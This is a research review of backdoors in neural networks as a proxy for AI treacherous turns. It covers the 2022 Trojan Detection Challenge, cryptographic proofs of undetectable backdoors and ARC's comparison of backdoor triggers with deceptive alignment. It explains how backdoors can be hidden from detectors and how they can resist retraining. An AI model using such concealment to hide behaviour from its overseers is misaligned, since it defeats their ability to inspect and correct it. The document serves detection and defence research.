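*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, like the 2021 paper, is written for researchers who run experiments, but it discusses existential risk throughout. Hendrycks and Mazeika introduce the subject gently, saying that many people think the probability is low and citing single-digit percentage estimates for the next century.

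They call backdoors "a microcosm for studying treacherous turns", and reach that conclusion in three steps:

1. Backdoor research has shown that a network can contain dangerous hidden behaviour after someone edits its weights or poisons its training data.
2. A misaligned AI, or an outsider, could hide malicious behaviour so that it emerges abruptly at a chosen time.
3. A future AI that makes plans could have some that its designers do not know about, including plans for a treacherous turn.

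Experiments support the first step. The other two describe possibilities, and the first step supports them only in part, because planting a behaviour does not show that training would produce it on its own. The argument therefore supports practising detection on backdoors more than it supports expecting treacherous turns.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "microcosm" for a present-day problem that captures "many salient properties" of a future one, and they describe microcosms as simpler subproblems of the harder problem. This is a stronger claim than the one in the newsletter, where backdoors were only a related problem. A backdoored sign classifier passes ordinary tests and changes abruptly, as a deceptive AI would, but it makes no plans. Finding its yellow sticker is also not obviously a part of finding an AI's secret plan, as it would be if one were literally a subproblem of the other. (In 2024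 ARC set out the comparison more formally, as a game between an attacker and a defender.)

Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipate the complaint that microcosms are unrealistic. They argue that a problem with too many futuristic requirements is too hard to study with current methods. A simpler problem with a measurable goal lets researchers test ideas quickly, discard the bad ones and build on one another's results. They think most progress in machine learning has come this way.

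Quick feedback is a good reason to start with something simple, but it helps only if the score measures something relevant. A team could raise its AUROC on image classifiers for years without learning how to find a plan. Whether backdoors are a useful microcosm depends on which properties matter for detection, a question the paper does not try to settle.

### A security paper with a new purpose

Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their work might affect existential risk. They filled in five example sheets for published papers, including one for *Neural Cleanse*, the trigger-inversion method by Wang, Yao and colleagues. That paper is about outside attackers, but the sheet lists treacherous turns as the first danger the work addresses.

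The sheet calls it promising that the method can remove a backdoor even when the trigger it recovers does not match the attacker's. Wang, Yao and colleagues achieved this by retraining a network with the recovered trigger, but when they disabled neurons instead, the attacker's real trigger still mostly worked. For someone worried about hidden objectives, the failed repair is at least as relevant as the successful one, because a developer could easily mistake it for a success.

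Another answer on the sheet argues that because backdoors in today's self-driving cars could kill people on a small scale, it is "not unreasonable" to think that treacherous turns in future systems could kill people on a large one. The comparison is weak because the harm a future AI could do depends on its abilities and on what it controls, and we can learn little about either from a sabotaged car. The sheet's more specific example is a drug-design service with a backdoor that lets someone bypass its safety locks and design a biological weapon. That would be a disaster, but a human attacker would be behind it.

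In the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika are more careful about the comparison itself, and admit that the work might be irrelevant to existential risk if current backdoors are "very different from what real hidden functionality in advanced AI looks like". They see at least some chance that the work will carry over, partly because they expect future systems to rely on deep learning, as current ones do. They also argue that the ability to find backdoors will not come automatically with more capable AI, since people cannot find them unaided even in today's networks.

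### The competition's website and its paper

The 2021 paper had called for a competition between attackers and auditors, and Mazeika, Hendrycks and others organised one, the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), for that year's NeurIPS conference. They begin the competition's website with security, describing backdoors as a growing concern and asking whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They also ask how hard it is to detect hidden functionality "that is trying to stay hidden", although in the competition the people who trained the networks were the ones trying to hide it.

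The organisers again begin with security under the heading "Why participate?", and add that a good detector would probably require some understanding of what happens inside a network. They then say that future AI systems might deceive people to achieve their goals or win approval, and might take a treacherous turn once they had enough leverage. The organisers call backdoors "the closest modern analogue" to this risk and therefore a microcosm for studying it.

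Much of this passage comes from the earlier papers. The remark that an AI might deceive people "not out of malice" is in both the revised 2021 paper and *X-Risk Analysis*, and the sentence about the microcosm is nearly the same as one in *X-Risk Analysis*. The website also directs participants to lecture materials from a course on ML safety. Like the 2021 paper, the course lists backdoors under monitoring.

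The website's description of backdoors as the "closest modern analogue" to a treacherous turn is new, and it is the strongest version of the claim in any of these texts. However, the website does not compare backdoors with any alternative. An obvious candidate is the digital organisms in the 2021 paper. They learned to hide from a monitor without anyone planting that behaviour, whereas a backdoor is planted. But they were not neural networks, so they offered little practice in inspecting one. Backdoors may have been the closest analogue for studying detection, but not for studying how the behaviour arises.

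In the competition's paper, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) discuss hidden behaviour, security and the balance between attack and defence, but do not mention treacherous turns, deceptive AI or existential risk. They say that detectors could scan public collections of models, and that analysing a backdoor could help a defender understand "the attacker's intentions". They attribute intentions only to people. They come closest to the website's argument when they hope the competition will encourage research on "detecting hidden behavior in machine learning systems", which could include a hidden objective but does not have to.

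One possible reason for the omission is that the paper's 19 authors included contestants, because the organisers had promised co-authorship to the winning teams. These contestants had signed up for a contest about backdoors, and some might not have wanted their names on a claim about future AI. Another is that the paper was a record of the competition, whereas the website was meant to attract contestants. The organisers did not hide their wider motives, since every contestant could read them on the website. But a researcher who later found only the paper would not learn from it that some of its authors saw the competition as practice for finding a deceptive AI.

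Hendrycks worked on all of these texts, and Mazeika worked on the three from *X-Risk Analysis* onwards. Sidney Hough and Huichen Li, whom Hendrycks and Mazeika thank for comments on *X-Risk Analysis*, also co-wrote the competition paper. Because the texts share contributors, their agreement about the comparison does not show that several groups reached it independently.

### Winning researchers over with interesting problems

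In his Alignment Newsletter comment, Hendrycks describes a deliberate strategy to get more than a third of the machine-learning research community working on safety. He thought arguments from what he calls "alignment philosophy" would not achieve that, so he would try "winning them over with interesting problems" and make sure safety work brought prestige. He also told the alignment community to stop being territorial and to welcome very capable researchers who did not post on its forums or subscribe to effective altruism.

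His main argument was that making AI safe would require many small improvements, too many for the few people already motivated by existential risk. He thought most academics would not consider a research agenda that was only about AGI, and that if they would not work on existing dangers, they would be even less likely to take up unfamiliar ones.

He and his co-authors also believed the work had to start early. Both *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and *X-Risk Analysis* cite a 1984 report on military aircraft for the estimate that about three-quarters of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. If that holds for AI, safety work that waits until everyone accepts the argument about existential risk could come too late to influence most of those decisions.

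Backdoors suit this strategy well. They are a real security problem, so a researcher can work on them without any opinion about treacherous turns, and the work is still useful if the comparison turns out to be wrong. Progress is easy to measure and publish. According to the forum post, backdoor research is also unlikely to make AI more capable in general, a side effect Hendrycks worried about in other kinds of safety research. The competition could supply the prestige, with prize money, a talk at a NeurIPS workshop and co-authorship for the winners.

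The strategy also has drawbacks, because the reason for studying a problem affects how people study it. A researcher who hears only about attackers will sensibly assume that somebody planted the behaviour, that the trigger can be added to an input, and that weaknesses from ordinary training are false alarms. TrojAI's teams worked on those assumptions and built filters to discard natural trojans. Someone looking for hidden objectives would question all three assumptions. Hendrycks wanted to steer the field towards existential risk, and it is hard to see how researchers could move in that direction without being told that this was the goal.

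Leaving out the argument also protects it from criticism. Security researchers were best placed to judge whether a planted backdoor resembles a behaviour that nobody planted, but neither the 2021 paper nor the competition paper made that claim to them. The website made the claim in its strongest form, but omitted all the criticisms on the Effective Altruism Forum and the warning on the *Neural Cleanse* sheet. Readers who were already inclined to care about the problem got the fullest list of doubts.

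It would be unfair to call this deception, because the security reasons were genuine and Hendrycks explained his approach in public, where any machine-learning researcher could have read it. Still, few of them would have had a reason to look in an alignment newsletter for the motives behind a machine-learning paper. The 2021 paper could have said in one sentence that some of its authors also saw backdoors as practice for detecting deceptive AI, and that the likeness might not hold, but Hendrycks evidently thought that saying so might put readers off.

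## What did the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge test, and what were the results?

The Trojan Detection Challenge ran from July to November 2022 as an official NeurIPS competition. Its organisers told contestants that backdoors were a way to study treacherous turns, but the experiment used small image classifiers with planted backdoors. The organisers wanted to know whether the person hiding a backdoor or the person looking for it has the advantage. They offered prizes to opponents who adapt to the detectors, whom TrojAI had excluded.

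According to Mazeika and colleagues, recent detectors often scored above 90% AUROC against existing attacks, but there were also signs that an attacker could make backdoors much harder to find.

### The networks and the tasks

The organisers trained 8,000 networks on four standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs with 10 and 100 labels), and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Each backdoored network had one trigger, which made it give the same randomly chosen label to any image. Some triggers were small rectangles of random pixels, each with its own size and position. Others were random noise blended into the whole picture.

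The organisers designed these backdoors to be harder to detect than usual. The networks closely resembled clean ones and did not respond to patterns that were merely similar to the trigger. Mazeika and several co-authors describe such backdoors in a companion paper, *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2023).

There were four tracks in the first round and one in the final round.

| Track | Networks | Task | Measure |
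|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,000, half backdoored | Say how likely each network is to have a backdoor | AUROC |
| Target label | 2,000, all backdoored | Name the label that the trigger produces | Accuracy |
| Trigger location | 2,000, all backdoored | Mark the position and shape of the trigger | Overlap |
| Hard-to-detect backdoors | 200 built by each team | Hide backdoors from three detectors | Highest AUROC of the three, lower is better |
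| Final round | 1,000, half backdoored | Detect backdoors made by a method from the previous track | AUROC |

In the detection track, contestants received 1,000 labelled networks to train their detectors and 1,000 for practice. The organisers ranked contestants on another 1,000 networks with secret labels. The next two tracks had 500 networks for training, 500 for practice and 1,000 for the ranking.

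The measure of overlap is called intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

where $P$ is the set of pixels that the contestant marks and $T$ is the set that the trigger really covers. Suppose the trigger is a square of five by five pixels, and the contestant marks a square of the same size, two pixels too far right and two too low. The squares share 9 pixels and together cover 41, so the IoU is about 22%.

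Contestants could not train extra networks, because that would have favoured teams with more computing power. They could use any number of clean images and look for patterns across all the test networks, for example by clustering them.

A week after the first round opened, the organisers added a rule because a contestant had found a loophole in the practice networks. *Addition to the competition rules*, a notice on the competition's forum, banned the use of features that had nothing to do with backdoors and would be easy to remove. One example was a counter in the network's file that recorded how many batches of training data the network had processed. A detector could use this counter to tell networks with backdoors from those without, because the organisers had trained the two kinds differently.

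### Participation and prize money

Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made a total of 1,210 submissions. The competition's *Prizes* page lists a prize pool of $50,000. First place in the detection track was worth $10,000, twice as much as first place in any other track.

The sources disagree about who funded the prizes. Mazeika and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, for the prize money, and the competition's website also names it as the sponsor. But the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had already listed a $50,000 grant for the prizes in its *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, enough to cover the entire pool.

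FTX collapsed in November 2022, within days of the competition's end. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records a $1,433,000 grant, dated February 2023, to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks co-founded. The money was for a philosophy fellowship, but Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, says it also supported prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022. Most likely, the Future Fund promised the prize money and Open Philanthropy provided it after FTX failed, but none of these documents confirms this or shows whether any FTX money reached the winners.

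In either case, the money came from people worried about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy lists its grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, described the contest as identifying whether a network "will suddenly change behavior if certain unknown conditions are met". That description would fit a treacherous turn equally well, since it doesn't mention an attacker.

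### The scores

The table gives the scores of the top three entries in each track. For the fourth track, the last column gives the score of the organisers' own hard-to-detect backdoors. For every other track, it gives the score of the best existing detector, which was always Neural Cleanse.

| Track | First | Second | Third | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.5% | 73.7% |
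| Target label | 98.6% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 55.7% |
| Trigger location | 28.4% | 28.1% | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| Hard-to-detect backdoors (lower is better) | 49.3% | 52.6% | 54.2% | 73.9% |
| Final round | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 60.3% |

The detection track's test set had 500 backdoored and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network. The winning team, Exness, ranked about 50 of these pairs incorrectly, compared with about 66,000 for Neural Cleanse.

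Some of that gap may be due to how the organisers ran the older detectors. When a contestant asked about the "state-of-the-art baselines", Mazeika, posting as mmazeika in *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), replied that the organisers had rewritten Neural Cleanse themselves and adapted ABS to the competition's networks. They planned to ask the original authors to check both versions but had not yet done so. An imperfect copy of Neural Cleanse would make the winners' improvement look larger than it was but would not affect their near-perfect scores.

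### Hiding from known detectors

In the fourth track, each team built 200 digit classifiers with triggers and target labels that the organisers specified. The triggers had to work at least 97% of the time on average. The organisers' server then tested the networks with three detectors. One was MNTD, the meta-classifier. The server trained it on some of the team's networks and tested it on the rest, so its training data included the same kind of backdoor it had to detect.

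The other two detectors were fixed. One used the network's accuracy. The second, as the competition's *Tracks* page explains, put random triggers on images and checked whether the network's answers favored one label. This test can expose a carelessly made backdoor because such a backdoor often responds to patterns other than its own trigger.

The best of the three detectors had an AUROC of 94.1% against ordinary backdoors, 73.9% against the organisers' harder version, and 49.3% against those made by the winner, Di Tang.

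However, the measure was flawed because it treated an AUROC of 20% as better hiding than 50%, which gave contestants a reason to push the two fixed detectors below chance. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could have reversed those detectors' predictions and found the submitted backdoors more often than by chance. Scoring each detector by its distance from 50% would have avoided the problem.

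They report that all the winning entries were still better hidden than the organisers' backdoors after allowing for this, and that MNTD really did do no better than chance. As far as they knew, nobody had completely evaded MNTD before when it could be trained on the backdoors it had to detect.

The track also raised an ethical question, because it paid people to invent backdoors that defenders could not find. The organisers compared this to gain-of-function research, biology experiments that give an organism new abilities, sometimes making a germ more dangerous in order to study it. They argued that researchers in this field usually find defences against new attacks, and that the competition gave defenders the resources to do so. They also argued that if undetectable attacks are possible, defenders are better off knowing. The contestants worked only with toy networks, so nobody put a harmful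 backdoor into an advanced model.

Using toy networks limited the immediate danger, though someone could still try the same ideas on larger models. The argument about new defences soon gained some support when contestants in the final round found one of the new kinds of backdoor within the three days they were given.

### Finding the backdoors anyway

The organisers had planned to use the first-place method from the fourth track in the final round, but they used the second-place method, from NJUST, instead. The organisers' paper does not explain the change. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 60.3% on the resulting networks, and MNTD and ABS were at chance, but Di Tang and the IUB team both scored 100%. IUB took the first prize because the rules barred the winner of the fourth track from winning money in the final.

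So a backdoor can defeat the best-known detectors and still be easy to find with a new one. Mazeika and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the detection track, where the older detectors had also done badly. Testing a new attack only against published detectors therefore reveals little about how well hidden it is.

Under the rules, teams would get no labelled networks for the final round and had to reuse their first-round detectors unchanged. If they kept to this, their detectors worked on a kind of backdoor that had not been in their training data. The final task was still fairly similar to the first, because the networks were again digit classifiers and the first round had included hundreds of those.

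Several of the best detectors made little or no use of triggers. For the digit and photograph networks, Exness used weight analysis like that in TrojAI, training a simple model on statistics of each layer's weights. With only 1,000 examples, a classifier would struggle to learn which of a network's many weights matter, so the statistics reduce them to a short list of numbers. IUB instead gave the weights directly to a deep network of a type designed for time series. Some winning entries also used trigger inversion, including those of HRI, which won the target-label and trigger-location tracks. Most winning teams used different methods for different kinds of network.

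*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) had already reported finding every backdoor on commonly used datasets by checking the last layer for a label whose weights stood out. The organisers were surprised that examining the weights also worked on backdoors designed to be hard to detect. They took this as good news for defenders, because it suggests that an attacker may find it difficult to plant a backdoor without leaving a mark on the weights.

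It is less clear what that mark is. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of the weights did not separate backdoored networks from clean ones at all in a set of TrojAI networks, although a network that reacts strongly to a small trigger might be expected to have larger weights. Yet a classifier that received the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time. The weights clearly contained some information about the backdoor, but the researchers had no good explanation for this result.

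Huster and colleagues also built a detector that works on the weights themselves and tried it on the Challenge's networks. It selects up to 1,000 informative weights, multiplies each by a learned number and adds up the results. The units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network does, so two equivalent networks may store the same weights in a different order. They therefore sorted each layer's weights by value. If one layer has the weights 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8, and another has 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1, both become −0.1, 0.3 and 0.8.

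Sorting raised the AUROC from 54% to 87% for the digit networks, from 71% to 100% for CIFAR-10 and from 44% to 90% for traffic signs. For CIFAR-100, it was 100% with or without sorting. Even a very simple calculation can therefore find most of these backdoors if it is trained on labelled networks.

### The dependence on labelled examples

Huster and colleagues found that their detector generally needed about 50 labelled networks to work well. Contestants in the detection track had 1,000, which the organisers had made in the same way as the test networks. The contestants' detectors may have learned signs of how the organisers made a network as well as signs of a backdoor. The banned counter was a crude sign of how a network was made. The rules allowed any feature that came from the trained weights, which could contain subtler signs.

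The organisers offered $500 for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks, but their paper reports no scores for it.

In later tests, results were mixed when the training examples didn't match the networks being tested. Huster and colleagues trained their detector on clothing classifiers with one type of trigger, and it scored between 83% and 100% on classifiers with a different type. But in a TrojAI round where the training and test networks differed more, the main version of their detector scored 52%, barely better than chance. A form of trigger inversion did well in that round.

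Nobody has labelled examples of a hidden objective that arose by itself. But such an objective might be easier to find in one respect, because nobody would have designed it to fool a particular detector, as the teams in the fourth track did with their backdoors. The competition provides no evidence on which difference would matter more.

The networks were also all small image classifiers. Mazeika and colleagues left out language models because nobody had yet studied hard-to-detect backdoors in them. They did not think this reduced the competition's value, since some detection methods had already been adapted from images to text. However, TrojAI's teams found such adaptation difficult. Both Huster and colleagues and Reese and colleagues also warn that weight analysis may fail on models with a lot of spare capacity.

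The competition also did not settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in the long run. The attackers built their networks to evade three known detectors, and the defenders then responded. The scores might have fallen again if attackers had been given a chance to build backdoors to evade the new detectors that examine weights.

### Knowing that something is hidden

Contestants were much worse at locating a trigger than at detecting a backdoor. HRI won with an overlap score of 28.4%, which is what two patches of equal size would get if each covered about 44% of the other. HRI's guesses usually touched the real trigger, while MNTD's often missed it completely. Even a contestant with a perfect score in this track would not have recovered the trigger's pattern, because contestants only had to mark the rectangle that contained it.

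A contestant might score low despite finding a working trigger, since a network can have working triggers that the attacker did not plant. Mazeika and colleagues think this was a minor problem in the challenge, because they had trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers.

The target-label track went much better, with HRI naming the correct label for 98.6% of the networks. Contestants could often tell which wrong answer a network would give, but had only a rough idea of what would trigger it. They knew that every network in the track was backdoored, and they had at most 100 labels to choose from. A developer looking for a hidden objective would not have that help. Even a detector with a near-perfect AUROC might show only that a model had a hidden objective, not what the objective was or when the model would act on it.

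In one track of the 2023 competition, which used language models, contestants received a model with thousands of backdoors and had to discover their triggers, according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023). A separate track asked them to make a safety-trained model misbehave. *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, a contestant's account, describes having to find the exact phrase that the organisers had used in training, rather than any phrase that produced the planted output. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), which examines the results, reports that contestants could make the model produce the planted outputs far more easily than they could recover the original triggers. Other phrases could produce the same outputs and were difficult to distinguish from the planted triggers.

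## Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

In the 2022 Challenge, attackers evaded the known detectors and defenders responded with new ones. Three months before the Challenge opened, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) had proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can sometimes end this cycle by using cryptographic tools to plant backdoors that no practical detector will find. Kim stressed in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that the result also covers detectors nobody has invented yet.

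In their main example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can find a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last few digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve it. The firm then sells this service to applicants.

### Two kinds of tester

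The definition of "undetectable" compares an honest training procedure with the attacker's. A tester receives a classifier from one of the two and must guess which procedure produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\bigr| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

where $h$ is an honestly trained classifier, $\tilde{h}$ is a backdoored one, and $A$ outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a number that sets the level of security. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of $n$. If a test flags 30% of backdoored classifiers, it must therefore flag practically 30% of clean ones too, and its AUROC is 50%.

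Whether a backdoor can be detected depends heavily on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while a white-box tester has the complete network, including every weight. TrojAI's teams and the Challenge's contestants had white-box access. White-box undetectability is a much stronger guarantee than black-box undetectability.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for both kinds of tester, and another about whether a backdoor can survive further training.

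| Kind of model | What the tester can see | Assumption | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist | Add an undetectable backdoor |
| Random Fourier features (one hidden layer) | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | Add an undetectable backdoor |
| Random ReLU network (one hidden layer) | Weights and training data | The planted clique problem is hard | Add an undetectable backdoor |
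| Any neural network | Not applicable | None | Rebuild the network so that further training leaves it unchanged |

A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions, and the planted clique problem involves finding a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a random network. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that these problems are hard. But one-way functions are enough to build digital signatures, and lattice problems underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, so an efficient way to break either would cause serious problems well beyond machine learning.

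### Hiding a backdoor behind a signature

The black-box result uses digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to produce signatures and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check them. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many other signed messages.

The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the classifier's output with the one the attacker wants. Otherwise it leaves the output unchanged. Gu and colleagues described the same arrangement of classifier, trigger detector and switch for the stop sign, but here only the holder of the signing key can produce the trigger.

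A simpler version without signatures shows why querying the model doesn't help. Suppose the switch responds only if an input meets 100 secret yes-or-no conditions. A random input has a 1 in $2^{100}$ chance of meeting them all, or about 1 in $10^{30}$. But someone who reads the weights can find the conditions and use the backdoor. With signatures, the network contains only the public key, which doesn't help anyone make a trigger. Trigger inversion would fail too, since finding a working trigger would require forging a signature.

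A white-box tester might still recognise the signature checker and conclude that the network has a backdoor. The proof covers only the black-box case.

### Tampering with the random numbers

The white-box result for random Fourier features applies to a network with one hidden layer. An honest trainer draws the first layer's weights at random, leaves them alone, and trains only the second layer. The network's answer is

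$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\right)$$

where $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random, $w_i$ is a trained weight, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ gives +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum.

The attacker chooses a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-cycles, which reverses its sign. Suppose two hidden units output 0.8 and −0.3 and have trained weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum is 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24, so the answer is +1. After the attacker adds $s$, the outputs are −0.8 and 0.3, the weighted sum is −0.24, and the answer is −1.

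To someone who doesn't know $s$, the attacker's vectors look like ordinary random ones. The proof shows that an efficient method of telling them apart would also solve the lattice problems. The result for random ReLU networks, which replace the cosine with a different function, uses the same approach with a different hidden pattern.

The attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers. The firm can use the data and training procedure that the bank specified, and even show the bank the random numbers it used. The bank could protect itself by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the firm had followed the procedure. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is much harder to arrange if the bank relies on the firm's expertise to decide how to train the model.

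This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version avoids. The attacker adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting the original from the altered version.

### Removing what nobody can detect

A bank that can't detect a backdoor might try to remove it by training the network a little further. The last result in the table shows that an attacker can prevent this by combining three copies of the network and taking a majority vote of their answers. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts a weight only if a small change to it would reduce the error, so it leaves the network as it is. A bank that inspected the weights could presumably spot the three copies, however, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

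A more promising defence runs the classifier on many copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the relation between inputs and correct answers is smooth enough, this neutralises any backdoor that relies on small changes to the input, and the bank doesn't need to know whether there was one. But the bank has to know roughly how large the attacker's change can be. If it is large, the noise needed to mask it may make the classifier useless.

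### How far the theorems reach

These theorems show that an attacker can build some backdoors that nobody can find, but not that all backdoors are undetectable. They are consistent with the detectors' strong results in the Challenge, because the organisers had not built cryptography into those networks. The theorems also don't show that a behaviour which arose in ordinary training would be undetectable, because each proof requires somebody to generate a secret key and then alter the network or its random numbers.

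The white-box results of 2022 also cover only very simple networks. Engineers usually start from random weights but then train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive this training.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to networks with many layers. The first layer must be fixed, random and compress the input, and the later layers must not exaggerate or flatten differences too much. If the first layer compresses enough, even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guessing. Unlike the 2022 keys, which make a small change to an input that reverses the answer, this backdoor's key turns any input into a distant one for which the network produces almost the same output.

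Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the backdoor for random Fourier features. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as powerful as those the key provides. The tampering is still undetectable, but the key gives the attacker no advantage.

Other researchers have worked on practical versions. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether ordinary numerical software is enough to build one, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature method to image classifiers and explores uses that would make machine learning more secure. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an extension to language models, but it requires even the honest models to contain deliberately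 scrambled circuits, which ordinary models do not have.

### The correspondence with deceptive alignment

In 2024 ARC applied this theory to hidden objectives. Its essay matches the parts of a backdoor attack to the parts of deceptive alignment, and the accompanying paper adds the distribution of inputs to the comparison.

| Backdoor attack | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original model | Robustly aligned model, which goes on behaving well outside training |
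| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
| Backdoor trigger | Defection trigger, an input with clues that the model is no longer in training |
| Usual inputs | Training inputs |
| Attacker | Training process |

In the last row, which is the boldest, ARC treats training itself as the adversary, since nobody plants a deceptive objective. This is a cautious choice. If a defence could beat every possible attacker, it would also work against whatever training produced, and nobody would need to know how training produces deception.

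Under this correspondence, the 2022 theorem means that in the worst case nobody can efficiently tell a deceptively aligned model from an aligned one by inspecting it. But it might be enough for a developer to check each input as it arrives and recognise a defection trigger before acting on the model's answer. The essay calls this dynamic detection. Static detection judges the model without any particular input. STRIP, which blends each incoming image with others, is a simple dynamic method.

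### The attacker and the defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model dynamic detection as a game. The game uses a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, each of which maps every input to 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from the class.
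2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs:

$$f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

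Guessing wins half the time. The class is defendable if the defender can win almost always.

In a simple example of the game, the attacker picks from a class of locks. Each lock has 20 switches, and exactly one of the roughly one million settings opens it. Chance then picks a setting as the trigger. The trigger almost certainly doesn't open the original lock, so the backdoored lock must be the one lock it opens. The defender tries the trigger and says the lock is backdoored if it opens. The defender is wrong about once in a million games.

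The order of the steps is essential. Christiano and colleagues fix the original lock before the trigger is chosen at random, so the attacker has to insert a backdoor rather than remove an existing one. If the attacker could choose both locks after seeing the trigger, they would make the trigger open the original lock and some other setting open the backdoored one. Whichever pair the defender received, the setting would almost always fail to open the lock, and the defender could only guess.

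### Which classes can be defended

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the answer depends almost entirely on a measure of complexity called the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible pattern of answers. For the locks it is 1, since no lock opens with two different settings. For neural networks it is similar to the number of weights. Writing $d$ for the VC dimension, the defender's best chance of winning is

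$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

The defender's winning method is to learn the function again from scratch. Suppose the backdoored function differs from the original on one input in 10,000. If the defender records the backdoored function's answers to 2,000 random inputs, there is at least an 80% chance that they all match the original's, so a new function learned from them probably behaves like the original. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs to get several new functions, then flags the suspicious input if their most common answer differs from that of the function under test. The method works only if about 2,000 answers are enough to learn the function, so the complexity of the function class matters.

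The exact method takes far too long to run on large problems, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what an efficient defender can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class, an efficient defender can defend it with the same voting method. A class can also be easy to defend but hard to learn, though their example of one is artificial.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose every input is equally likely, the original tree always outputs "no", and the attacker may change the output for at most one input in 1,000. The new tree needs at least ten questions to single out the trigger, because each question at best halves the remaining inputs, and nine would leave one in 512. The defender therefore runs the tree on the input and raises an alarm if it goes through ten or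 more questions. False alarms are rare if the tree has at most 32 end points, because each end point that deep receives at most one in 1,024 inputs, which adds up to at most about 3%.

The hardest class is Boolean circuits of reasonable size, which are networks of logic gates. ARC considers them essentially as expressive as neural networks. For these circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that a program can be scrambled efficiently so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from.

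The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random but come from a secret key. To insert the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a modified one that works everywhere except on the trigger, hardcodes the opposite answer for the trigger, and scrambles the circuit. Without the original key, the correct answer on the trigger looks like a coin toss, so the defender can't tell that the attacker has reversed it.

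### The training process as an attacker

ARC identifies the main difficulty in its own argument. In its words, "an unconstrained adversary will always win", so the game has to restrict the attacker. But nothing guarantees that the same restriction applies to the training process.

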